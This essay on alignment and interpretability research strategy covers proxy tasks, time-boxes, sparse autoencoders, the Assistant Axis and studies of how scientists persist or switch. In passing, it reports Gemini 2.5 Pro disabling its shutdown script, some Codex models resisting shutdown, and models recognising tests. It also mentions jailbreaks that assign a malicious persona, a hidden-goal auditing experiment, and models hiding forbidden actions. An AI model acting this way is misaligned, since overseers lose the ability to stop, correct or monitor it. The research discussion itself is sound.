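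Some projects have a proxy task from the beginning. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to train a model on examples that all contained such a cue and keep it from learning the cue, without changing the examples. Several methods failed before they found that removing the internal activity corresponding to the unwanted concept worked.

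Other projects start from curiosity, and the time limits are mainly for these:

1. Choose a setting that looks valuable from several points of view and resembles future AI in important ways. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are one example, and real misbehaviour by released models is another. Tiny models usually don't qualify, because their quirks may not appear in larger ones, so Nanda's addition network would now need a special justification.
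2. Fix the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and expects other groups to need different periods. During this time-box, researchers can follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks.
3. Stop at least every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work has become a rabbit hole.
4. At the end, look for a proxy task that could show the insight is real. Researchers can choose it after the fact, and it can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect.
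5. If a genuine effort turns up no such task, drop the direction or extend the exploration once, again for a fixed period.

If the extension is as long as the original time-box, a direction gets four weeks in all.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, wanted to know what a model learns when it is trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions, word by word, with those of the base model it was made from. The predictions mostly matched but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back to correct itself. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it corrected itself fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when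 it should backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They found this proxy task last, after exploration had given them a hypothesis to test.

The two-week limit is flexible. In an appendix, the Google DeepMind team says that researchers can treat it as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they make a conscious decision to do so. They can also try several approaches to a hard problem for two weeks each, so someone who tries six spends twelve weeks on the problem. The rules therefore limit time on an approach more than time on a problem.

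### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team drew these rules partly from studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for much of 2024. At any point in a language model, the internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. While the model reads about Paris, for example, the components might stand for "city", "French" and "capital". The team hoped that SAEs could make any activity readable, which would have made much of interpretability far easier.

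Researchers usually scored an SAE by how few components it used and how much worse the model performed when the rewritten activity replaced the original. The team found designs that improved these scores. An error of zero would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and no one could say what an SAE with, for example, an 8% error could do that one with a 10% error couldn't. The team feels that it learned little about its central hope in the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which had applied the method to a small language model.

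The team learned much more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. One was probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect some property of the text. An ordinary probe can use all of that activity, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few readable SAE components would do better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. SAEs did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. When Anthropic's researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, SAEs did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

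SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study why models invent facts. They found components that were active when a model knew facts about the person or thing in the text, and others that were active when it didn't. By adjusting these components, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should collect examples of it instead. The team made SAEs a lower priority because it didn't think they were useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

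A two-week limit alone probably wouldn't have prevented the slow start. The SAE work looked promising throughout, because the method kept working on larger models and the scores kept rising. The team needed a task for testing whether higher scores mattered, so this case is better evidence for proxy tasks than for time-boxes. The verdict also applies only to the uses that people had tried. Others still thought SAEs were worth developing, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new "turn-averaged" SAE from June of that year.

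### A model that disabled its own shutdown

The team also advises people to try the simplest methods first, as Perez does. Its main example is a study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resists being shut down. The model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, requesting them one at a time. It was told that the computer would shut down before it finished the problems. The shutdown script was in the terminal, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

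This could be an early sign that Gemini wants to keep running. Examining the internal activity of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. They found instead that the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes prioritized the problems. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, so they stopped investigating.

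The change to the prompt is good evidence that Gemini's resistance depended on unclear priorities, but the explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team guesses that these models are attracted to anything that looks like a coding puzzle, but couldn't investigate because the models are closed. Even for Gemini, the test doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a firm instruction can override. Anyone who wants to know what the model prefers would need to investigate further, though a developer who only needs a prompt that works can ignore this possibility.

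### A month or two without a goal

Lindsey's team, which had five people when the post appeared, plans its work less. They take an interesting question or an odd behaviour and try whatever occurs to them until they understand it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the investigation.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. It began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was talking to real users. Several ways of altering the model's activity completely stopped it from mentioning tests, but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A team whose only task was to remove those mentions could have stopped after finding any one of these. Trying directly to increase misbehaviour would have been worse, because the researchers wanted to measure how much the model misbehaved.

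A longer exploration began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character a chatbot normally plays. Christina Lu led the project through MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors. According to the Google DeepMind post, her team explored without a clear goal for a month or two before it found a direction in the models' activity that seemed to track this character.

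Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, report how they found it in three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3:

1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a hive. With five sets of instructions and 240 questions, this gave 1,200 answers per character.
2. They kept the answers in which the model really took on the role and averaged its internal activity over them. Each average is a long list of numbers, which they treated as a point in space.
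3. They looked for the direction along which these points were most spread out. Bards and ghosts were towards one end of it, while consultants and reviewers were towards the other. The order was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.
4. They added the point for each model answering as itself. It was almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the way in from the edge. On the other nine directions they checked, it was much nearer the middle.

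The team then defined the "Assistant Axis" as the difference between a model's average activity when it answers as itself and when it plays other characters. This axis closely matched the direction of greatest spread they had already found.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it. Qwen normally gave its own name even when playing a debugger. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a malicious character. Without a push, those jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time.

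Models also moved along the axis without anyone pushing them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the models' own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more often it answered a harmful question afterwards, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance wasn't the only factor, since playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, even though both moved the model about as far.

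Finally, Lu and colleagues turned the discovery into a safeguard that stops a model from drifting too far. At each chosen layer it changes the activity h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity extends along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the activity extends only to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which extends the activity to 5. If it extends to 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

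In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked 80 times in 100 would still work more than 30 times. The team chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

The safeguard is the kind of proxy task that the DeepMind team asks for, but nobody could have proposed it before finding the axis. A two-week time-box with one two-week extension would have ended the exploration after four weeks, possibly before Lu's team had anything to test. However, this is one success from a group known for them, and there is no list of the group's failed explorations to compare it with.

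### Who can afford looser limits

The Google DeepMind team accepts that looser limits suit Lindsey's group because its members are among the first to look inside new models and can read private records of how those models were trained. They are therefore likely to find something interesting wherever they look. The DeepMind team also thinks they have excellent research taste, meaning a good sense of which leads to follow. It doubts that many of its readers are in this position.

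Access to a little-studied setting is a weaker reason to stay with a direction than it first appears, because it also makes switching more attractive. Suppose half of all directions in such a setting are good, and half of the good ones show signs of life within two weeks. A direction that shows none by then still has a 33% chance of being good, so a team with good access can worry less about rabbit holes. But a fresh direction in the same setting has a 50% chance.

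Access doesn't explain the assistant project very well either, because Lu and colleagues used models that anyone can download. The DeepMind team has had similar access, but when it searched the training transcripts of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for interesting behaviour, it was much less productive until it had a tentative North Star goal in mind.

Taste is hard to judge in oneself, but the post offers a rough test. Researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting should switch for a while to projects with a fixed proxy task, where they can build the skills that make later exploration more productive. As a compromise, the team often recommends that newer researchers choose a provisional proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it.

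### What a proxy task can miss

People can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could get a perfect score on a set of such cases and miss every strategic deception. The team suggests repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the goal, testing on other kinds of data, and replacing the task when it stops being a good guide, though this helps only with differences that somebody thinks of.

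The same problem affects tasks designed to test understanding. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. The DeepMind team admires this experiment and uses it to argue that a proxy task can measure whether people understand a model. But the team also points out that the investigators had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could find the goal by searching the text cleverly. Those investigators identified the goal correctly without showing that they could read it from the model's internal activity, as they would need to if a real model developed a goal that no document mentioned.

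One commenter thinks today's models are poor stand-ins for future ones. A researcher can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by making it begin its answer with "My secret plan is". This works partly because current models don't recognize the trick, so its success now may be weak evidence that it will work on later models. The commenter would rather train a model to recognize the trick and test methods on that model. One of the post's authors replied that this is fine for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that people would discover much by exploring an artificial model freely. The commenter broadly agreed about exploration, but still preferred artificial models for developing methods.

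The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a more basic objection. He thinks the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can almost never say in advance how such a discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo expects researchers to avoid this kind of work if they consider only plans that should produce useful results within ten years.

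In the appendix, the DeepMind team says he might be right about where breakthroughs come from. Its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be, but they all want some of the field to do it. They think there is already too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also think that "figuring out which ideas are the great ones" is harder than persevering with them. But they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

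Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from limited improvements. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody ever understands intelligence. Ngo doesn't deny this, but says it would involve getting lucky. He prefers work that could reveal something fundamental and whose success people would know about in advance. Changing the time-box wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether many partial improvements add up to a reliable reduction in risk. Another commenter objected that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

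When a question has no good proxy task yet, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting until models improve enough to provide one. Wentworth and TsviBT would presumably object that this leaves the hardest problems until last. A commenter on the post suggested an exception for people who can explain both why a proxy task is hard to find and why the question still deserves more work. The reply was that this seems reasonable but sets a high bar. Kwa's group at MIRI would have had trouble meeting it, since its members couldn't agree even afterwards on whether they had been making progress.

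### Reverse-engineering in late 2026

The post treats ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several rather than calling for an end to it, and describes its grand goals as far out of reach. One reason is superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, so nobody can understand the neurons one at a time. Researchers developed SAEs largely to untangle this mixture, but SAEs leave errors that the DeepMind team saw no sign of eliminating.

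Several groups have since gone back to studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description based on neurons can be as sparse as one based on SAEs. Steinhardt, who did the arithmetic on failing quickly, is a co-author.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, draws on many months of studying neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

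The essay also describes how an early mistake helped shape the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and it was the only such example they found. If this is correct, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks partly because nobody had thoroughly checked one striking result. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

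*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports a related result from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Earlier work mostly studied which inputs activate a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap also studied what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

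A network can be hard to explain even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Its sparsity figures come from a single model, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts tested made that model's predictions 2.9% worse. For the reply, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or piece of a word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a full explanation of even one predicted word gets longer as models grow.

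In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then gave neurons the kind of test the DeepMind team recommends. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find hidden behaviours. This partly resembles the findings on SAEs, which were also better at discovery than at detecting a known target. But neurons take less work to try because they don't need a second network.

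Although this work has made reverse-engineering look more promising, Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved away from reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work. It now does more research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies how models think at other levels of detail. The two companies' teams therefore agree more than they did about what to work on. They may still disagree about how to explore, since a project that should help with safety within 18 months can begin with two months of undirected exploration.

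Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the written reasoning was the easy first step that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown. If written reasoning becomes less informative, teams will more often need to examine a model's internal activity, and two weeks may not be long enough to make sense of what they find.

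## What do studies of scientists show about persistence and switching?

The Google DeepMind team chose its two-week limit from experience. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study comparing the findings of alignment researchers who persisted with those of researchers who switched. The nearest evidence comes from studies of biologists, paid laboratory volunteers and the records of scientists in general. Several of these studies include people who failed, which gives them an advantage over researchers' own stories.

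### Room to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied how funding affects research by comparing two funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds biologists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly pays for projects that the applicant has described in advance, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

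"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compares changes in the output of 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed in the mid-1990s with changes in the output of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but didn't get HHMI appointments. The comparison gives more weight to prizewinners who had resembled the HHMI scientists beforehand. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the least-cited paper they had written before their appointment. This suggests that they took bigger risks, because there is no obvious reason for flops to increase too if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well.

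HHMI also gives its scientists more money and prestige, though, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effects of those from the effect of the longer horizon. The result also isn't quite evidence for staying with one question, because the subjects of the HHMI scientists' papers changed more than those of the comparison group. Many of the HHMI scientists seem to have used their freedom to move to new topics.

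Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided selection effects by assigning people to pay schemes at random. In sessions of about an hour at a Harvard Business School laboratory, most of their 379 volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit. They also received a letter in which the "previous manager" recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so someone who moved there would usually lose money at first.

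The table covers the five main groups. A hundred "francs" were worth one dollar.

| How the volunteers earned money | Volunteers | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever the profit | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profit from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profit from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended after ten rounds if profits so far were below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
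| The same, with 250 francs as compensation if the game ended early | 78 | 65% |

People who earned a share of every round's profit mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. They were outside the business district in 51% of the first ten rounds, compared with 82% for those whose early profits didn't count. When they did explore, they also gave up sooner. The fixed-wage group earned the same whether or not they explored, and 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group paid from the last ten rounds.

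Everyone in this experiment saw a result after every round, so the feedback loops were equally short. The groups differed in when their results began to count. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence for running frequent tests within a longer commitment, and against supervisors judging a researcher by each morning's result. It also supports judging the researcher eventually, since the best group knew that the second half would count.

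But Ederer and Manso designed the task so that exploring was the right choice. They placed the best strategy far from the default and set the 800-franc threshold at a level that people could reach without exploring. If the business district had been the best location, the cautious group would have seemed to choose well. An hour-long lemonade stand task also can't show how people behave after five months without results. A group based partly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with an end date of April 2026, but the registry still lists it as ongoing.

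### Trying again after a failure

The NIH keeps the applications it rejects, so its records cover failures as well as successes. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied 776,721 applications by 139,091 investigators for the NIH's standard research grant between 1985 and 2015. Among investigators who failed repeatedly, it compared those who then won a grant with those who then submitted nothing for at least five years.

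The two groups had failed about equally often, so the winners hadn't simply tried more times. Among people with at least five failures in a row, the first applications had also scored about equally well. By the second application, the eventual winners were already doing better, and the time between their failures had begun to shrink. It followed roughly this pattern:

tₙ ≈ t₁ × n^(−γ)

Here t₁ is the first gap, tₙ is the nth and γ is about 0.35. If the first gap is 12 months, the second is a little over nine and the fourth about seven. The gaps of people who never won a grant didn't shrink in this way. Yin and colleagues could partly predict who would eventually succeed from the timing of the first three failures alone. Given one future winner and one person who would never win, their method picked out the future winner nearly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found similar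 patterns among startup founders and terrorist organisations.

To explain this, they modelled each attempt as a set of parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best recent version or writes a new one, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of writing a new one is (1 − x)^α, where x is the quality of the best recent version and a higher α makes the applicant more likely to reuse it.

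With α at 0.6, an applicant who has a version scoring 0.8 still has a 38% chance of rewriting it, and the new version has only a 20% chance of being better. An applicant who looks back at only the last attempt then loses the good version permanently, while one who looks back at the last two can recover it next time. In the model, that one extra attempt is enough for the second applicant to keep getting better and faster, while the first soon stops improving.

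This fits Steinhardt's experience of trying approach after approach without comparing the failures he already had, but the evidence is limited. Yin and colleagues measured reuse by checking which medical subject terms reappeared in later applications. They had enough data to do this only for people who eventually succeeded, so they can't tell whether those who failed reused less. Shrinking gaps between applications might also be a result of doing well, because an applicant with encouraging reviews has less to rewrite. The gaps still shrank when Yin and colleagues left out revised versions of the same application, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

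The study also can't show whether the people who stopped were right to stop. They count as unsuccessful partly because they stopped, and some might have won a grant on the next attempt.

### Exploring first, then concentrating

Many scientists publish most of their best-known work in one burst. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examines what people were doing just before and during such a burst. The study covers 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors, and measures each scientific paper's impact by its citations over ten years.

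They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by which ones cited the same earlier work, then calculated how widely the papers were spread across topics. On their scale, six papers on one topic score 0, three papers on each of two topics score about 0.39, and six papers on six topics score 1. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he was working on many subjects, and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, the technique that won him a Nobel Prize.

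A period of exploring followed by a period of focus coincided with the start of a hot streak 19.2% more often than chance would predict. This is a relative increase, so a baseline of 10% would rise to about 12%. Exploring without focusing afterwards coincided with the start of a hot streak less often than chance would predict, as did focusing without exploring first.

Both sides could cite this pattern, which resembles the DeepMind team's procedure of exploring freely and then choosing a proxy task. But scientists who find something exciting will naturally stay with it, so the discovery may cause the focus rather than result from it. If so, telling a researcher to focus after a fruitless exploration might do nothing. The data also cover only published papers, so they leave out any idea that someone tried for three weeks and dropped.

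Moving to a new area has a drawback as well, as the resulting papers are less often highly cited. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their own earlier work, across millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cited with those its author had cited over the previous three years. About 7% of the papers closest to an author's earlier work were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away.

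The penalty for switching could arise because people tend to leave an area when their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at moves prompted by outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a penalty there too. The penalty for switching has grown over the past five decades.

The two findings are compatible. Hill and colleagues scored each paper that resulted from a move, whereas Liu and colleagues looked at what came afterwards. A scientist might write four unremarkable papers in unfamiliar areas and then spend five years on the subject of the fifth. Hill and colleagues' large pivots are also much bigger than most of the switches that Perez or Nanda recommends. A researcher who switches from one question about a language model's reasoning to another will probably keep the same code, the same models and most of the same reading. Entering alignment from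 physics or philosophy is closer to what Hill and colleagues measured, and their finding might be a reason not to judge newcomers by their first few projects.

### How a whole field can drop the better method

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Researchers showed little interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers for the next two decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible for most ulcers, a discovery that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Scholars disagree about how much Palmer's study contributed to the lack of interest. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the case to introduce a 2010 model in which every scientist behaves sensibly and the group still abandons the better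 idea.

In a small version with invented numbers, three researchers can use an old method, which everyone knows works half the time, or a new one, which really works 60% of the time. Each begins as if they had already seen the new method succeed in four of six trials, so they expect it to work 67% of the time. They each try it five times, add the results to the six imagined trials, and then use whichever method looks better.

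| Researcher | Successes in five trials | Estimate from own results | Estimate after sharing all 15 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 45% | 48% |
| Second | 2 | 55% | 48% |
| Third | 3 | 64% | 48% |

If they keep their results to themselves, the first researcher goes back to the old method and the other two continue with the new one. If they share everything, all three estimates fall to 48% and everyone drops the new method. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the mistake goes undiscovered. Results this poor would occur about one time in ten. The researchers reasoned correctly, and their shared estimate used more evidence than any private one.

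Suppose the third researcher is stubborn and starts as if they had seen 40 successes in 60 trials, which is the same 67% rate but with ten times the weight. After the group shares results, this researcher's estimate is still 61%, so they carry on alone. If their next 20 trials include 12 successes, their colleagues' estimate rises to 54% and the whole group returns to the better method.

In Zollman's simulations, the two methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time. Each scientist made 1,000 attempts per round, so the better method produced one extra success on average, while chance typically moved the total by about 16. When scientists began with weak opinions, groups whose members shared results with only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than groups that shared everything. When they began with very strong opinions, the groups that shared everything did best. Groups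 with strong opinions and little sharing did badly because their members often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

The advice to share less has weaker support. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested the model with other parameter values and found that limiting communication helps only in a small range of cases, where the methods are hard to tell apart. When the methods differ more or each round produces more data, sharing everything does no harm. A more general idea has held up better: a group should keep several approaches going for a while and then settle on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving a team's decisions, including individual inertia, work by doing this.

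Alignment researchers share results quickly, through preprints and online forums, and a few large teams have a lot of influence. The history of research on individual neurons resembles the model in some ways, since much of the interpretability field had turned to other tools before Cammarata spent many months studying neurons. Even if Cammarata is wrong that most neurons are readable, those months tested the idea using little of the field's total effort.

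### What suits a researcher and what suits a field

The stubborn researcher in the example was useful to the group, but only because the new method happened to be better. If it had worked only 40% of the time, the first 15 results would have been typical, and the two flexible colleagues would have been right to leave. The stubborn one would have needed about 85 more trials, or 17 rounds of five, before their own estimate fell to 50%, and by then they would have had eight or nine fewer successes than someone who left at once. A person like this protects the group against dropping a better method too early, but bears the loss when the method is worse.

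Steinhardt's ordering rule doesn't account for this, because it is a method for one researcher to finish one project sooner, regardless of what everyone else is doing. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two directions, one with a 60% chance of being fruitful and the other with a 40% chance. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that one person is enough to find out whether a direction is fruitful. A researcher who wants the best chance of success should choose the first direction. If all ten do this, the field has a 60% chance of finding something. If one of them takes the second direction instead, the field's chance rises to 76%, but that person's own chance falls to 40%.

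Whether this is a sacrifice depends on how people receive credit. If everyone who worked on a successful direction shares the credit equally, each of ten people in the first direction can expect 6% of a discovery, and the lone researcher in the second can expect 40%. Even a selfish researcher then has reason to choose the less popular direction. But a newcomer who needs one solid result in the next six months to stay employed cares about each direction's chance of success, which is 60% for the first and 40% for the second, and should probably choose the first.

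This helps explain why experienced people can give conflicting but reasonable advice. A mentor wants a newcomer to succeed, and advice to leave stalled projects early may be good for nearly every individual who hears it. But if everyone follows it, slow research directions lose their last researchers. TsviBT and Wentworth are mostly worried about what the field neglects. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a particular reader should spend four years on the problem.

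This is similar to the critic's complaint that Perez's way of choosing projects produces work somebody else would have done anyway. In the example, the tenth person in the first direction adds nothing, but only because one person is enough. If a direction needs several people to carry it out well, as Perez believes many existing agendas do, the tenth person there may be more useful than the first person somewhere else.

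A funder can also give a field the variety it needs, without asking anyone to be unreasonable, by supporting a few unpopular directions for a fixed period and protecting those researchers from early judgement, much as HHMI does. These researchers should still publish what they find and listen to critics, because the model's results are worst when stubborn people are also isolated. Kwa's year at MIRI also shows the harm in hearing outside criticism late.

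### How far this applies to alignment

These time scales don't apply to alignment research. A biologist may need a year to breed animals and run one experiment, while someone studying a chatbot may get an answer within hours. HHMI's multi-year horizon therefore doesn't imply that an alignment researcher needs years before anyone checks their work, and the penalty-free half of the lemonade game doesn't mean that half of every project should be exploration. But it might still be useful not to penalize early failures and to tell researchers in advance the later date when their work will be judged.

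Quick experiments also make a field's mistakes easier to reverse. The group in Zollman's model is stuck because testing the abandoned method means giving up a round of work with the preferred one. If people dismissed a prompting method too early and a retest takes an afternoon, someone will probably try it out of curiosity. That is much less likely with a theory that takes two years to learn. The risk that everyone will abandon an approach too soon is therefore greatest for conceptual work, where fast feedback is also hardest to get.

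The success rates in Zollman's model stay fixed for 10,000 rounds, but in alignment a method that fails on this year's AI models may work on next year's, or the reverse. A direction that researchers were right to drop can therefore deserve another look six months later. Yin and colleagues note that old attempts can become useless when circumstances change, as when another group publishes the idea in a rejected grant application. Something similar probably happens faster in alignment, where a detailed study of one AI model may lose much of its value when its successor appears. If improvement depends on having earlier work to build on, people who stay with a question for a long time need to produce things that remain useful when models change, such as code, test sets and well-defined concepts.

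The most serious difficulty is how the studies measure success. Azoulay and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Hill and colleagues all rely on citations, which reflect what other researchers found useful or interesting. Wentworth complains that most alignment researchers are interested in the wrong problems. His invented newcomer Bob, who gets steady results on an easier problem, would count as a success by citations and Alice as a failure, which is the judgement Wentworth disputes. Grant decisions have the same weakness, since reviewers come from the field whose priorities are in question. Only the lemonade stand has a right answer independent of anyone's opinion, because Ederer and Manso programmed it in.

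## Do short deadlines and AI research agents favour speed?

Discoveries by the biologists HHMI funded would have been useful whenever they came, but many alignment researchers believe their own work can only help if it is ready before somebody builds the AGI that needs it. Alignment researchers also have AI agents that can run experiments, which those biologists never had. Either difference could seem to settle the question in favour of speed.

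### How much a deadline changes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that it wants its work to prove useful within about ten years, and that it gives extra weight to the next two to five. An invented example shows how such a deadline affects the choice between short and long projects. Suppose a researcher can do six one-year projects or one six-year project, and the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls in equal yearly steps from 95% after one year to 40% after six. On average, about four of the short projects finish before AGI. The long one has only a 40% chance of doing so, so it has to be worth about ten short projects to be the better choice, compared with six if there were no deadline. This favours short projects, but someone who thinks the long project is worth a hundred short ones should still choose it.

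The example assumes that a long inquiry is worthless until it is complete, which Wentworth would dispute. When he wrote *The Plan* in December 2021, his median forecast for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and he said he wouldn't change strategy much until that fell to about 18 to 24 months. Although he didn't expect to solve the whole problem in two years, he thought that even partial progress in reducing confusion was worth more than the same effort spent on anything else, and that when time ran short, researchers could build something from whatever they understood by then. He expected the building to take less than a year and included the remaining months as a margin. If a sixth of the long project becomes usable each year, the project again has to be worth only six short ones, so the deadline doesn't affect the choice.

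His rule requires somebody to notice when two years are left. On his 2021 forecast, the switch would come roughly between 2030 and 2035, but anyone who now expects AGI by the end of 2028 should already be switching. He also predicted that within about five years, or by about now, alignment would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, or at least that he would have a workable version himself. In late 2024 he still thought most of the field was avoiding the hard problems. If understanding comes more slowly than he expected, researchers will have less of it to build on in the last two years.

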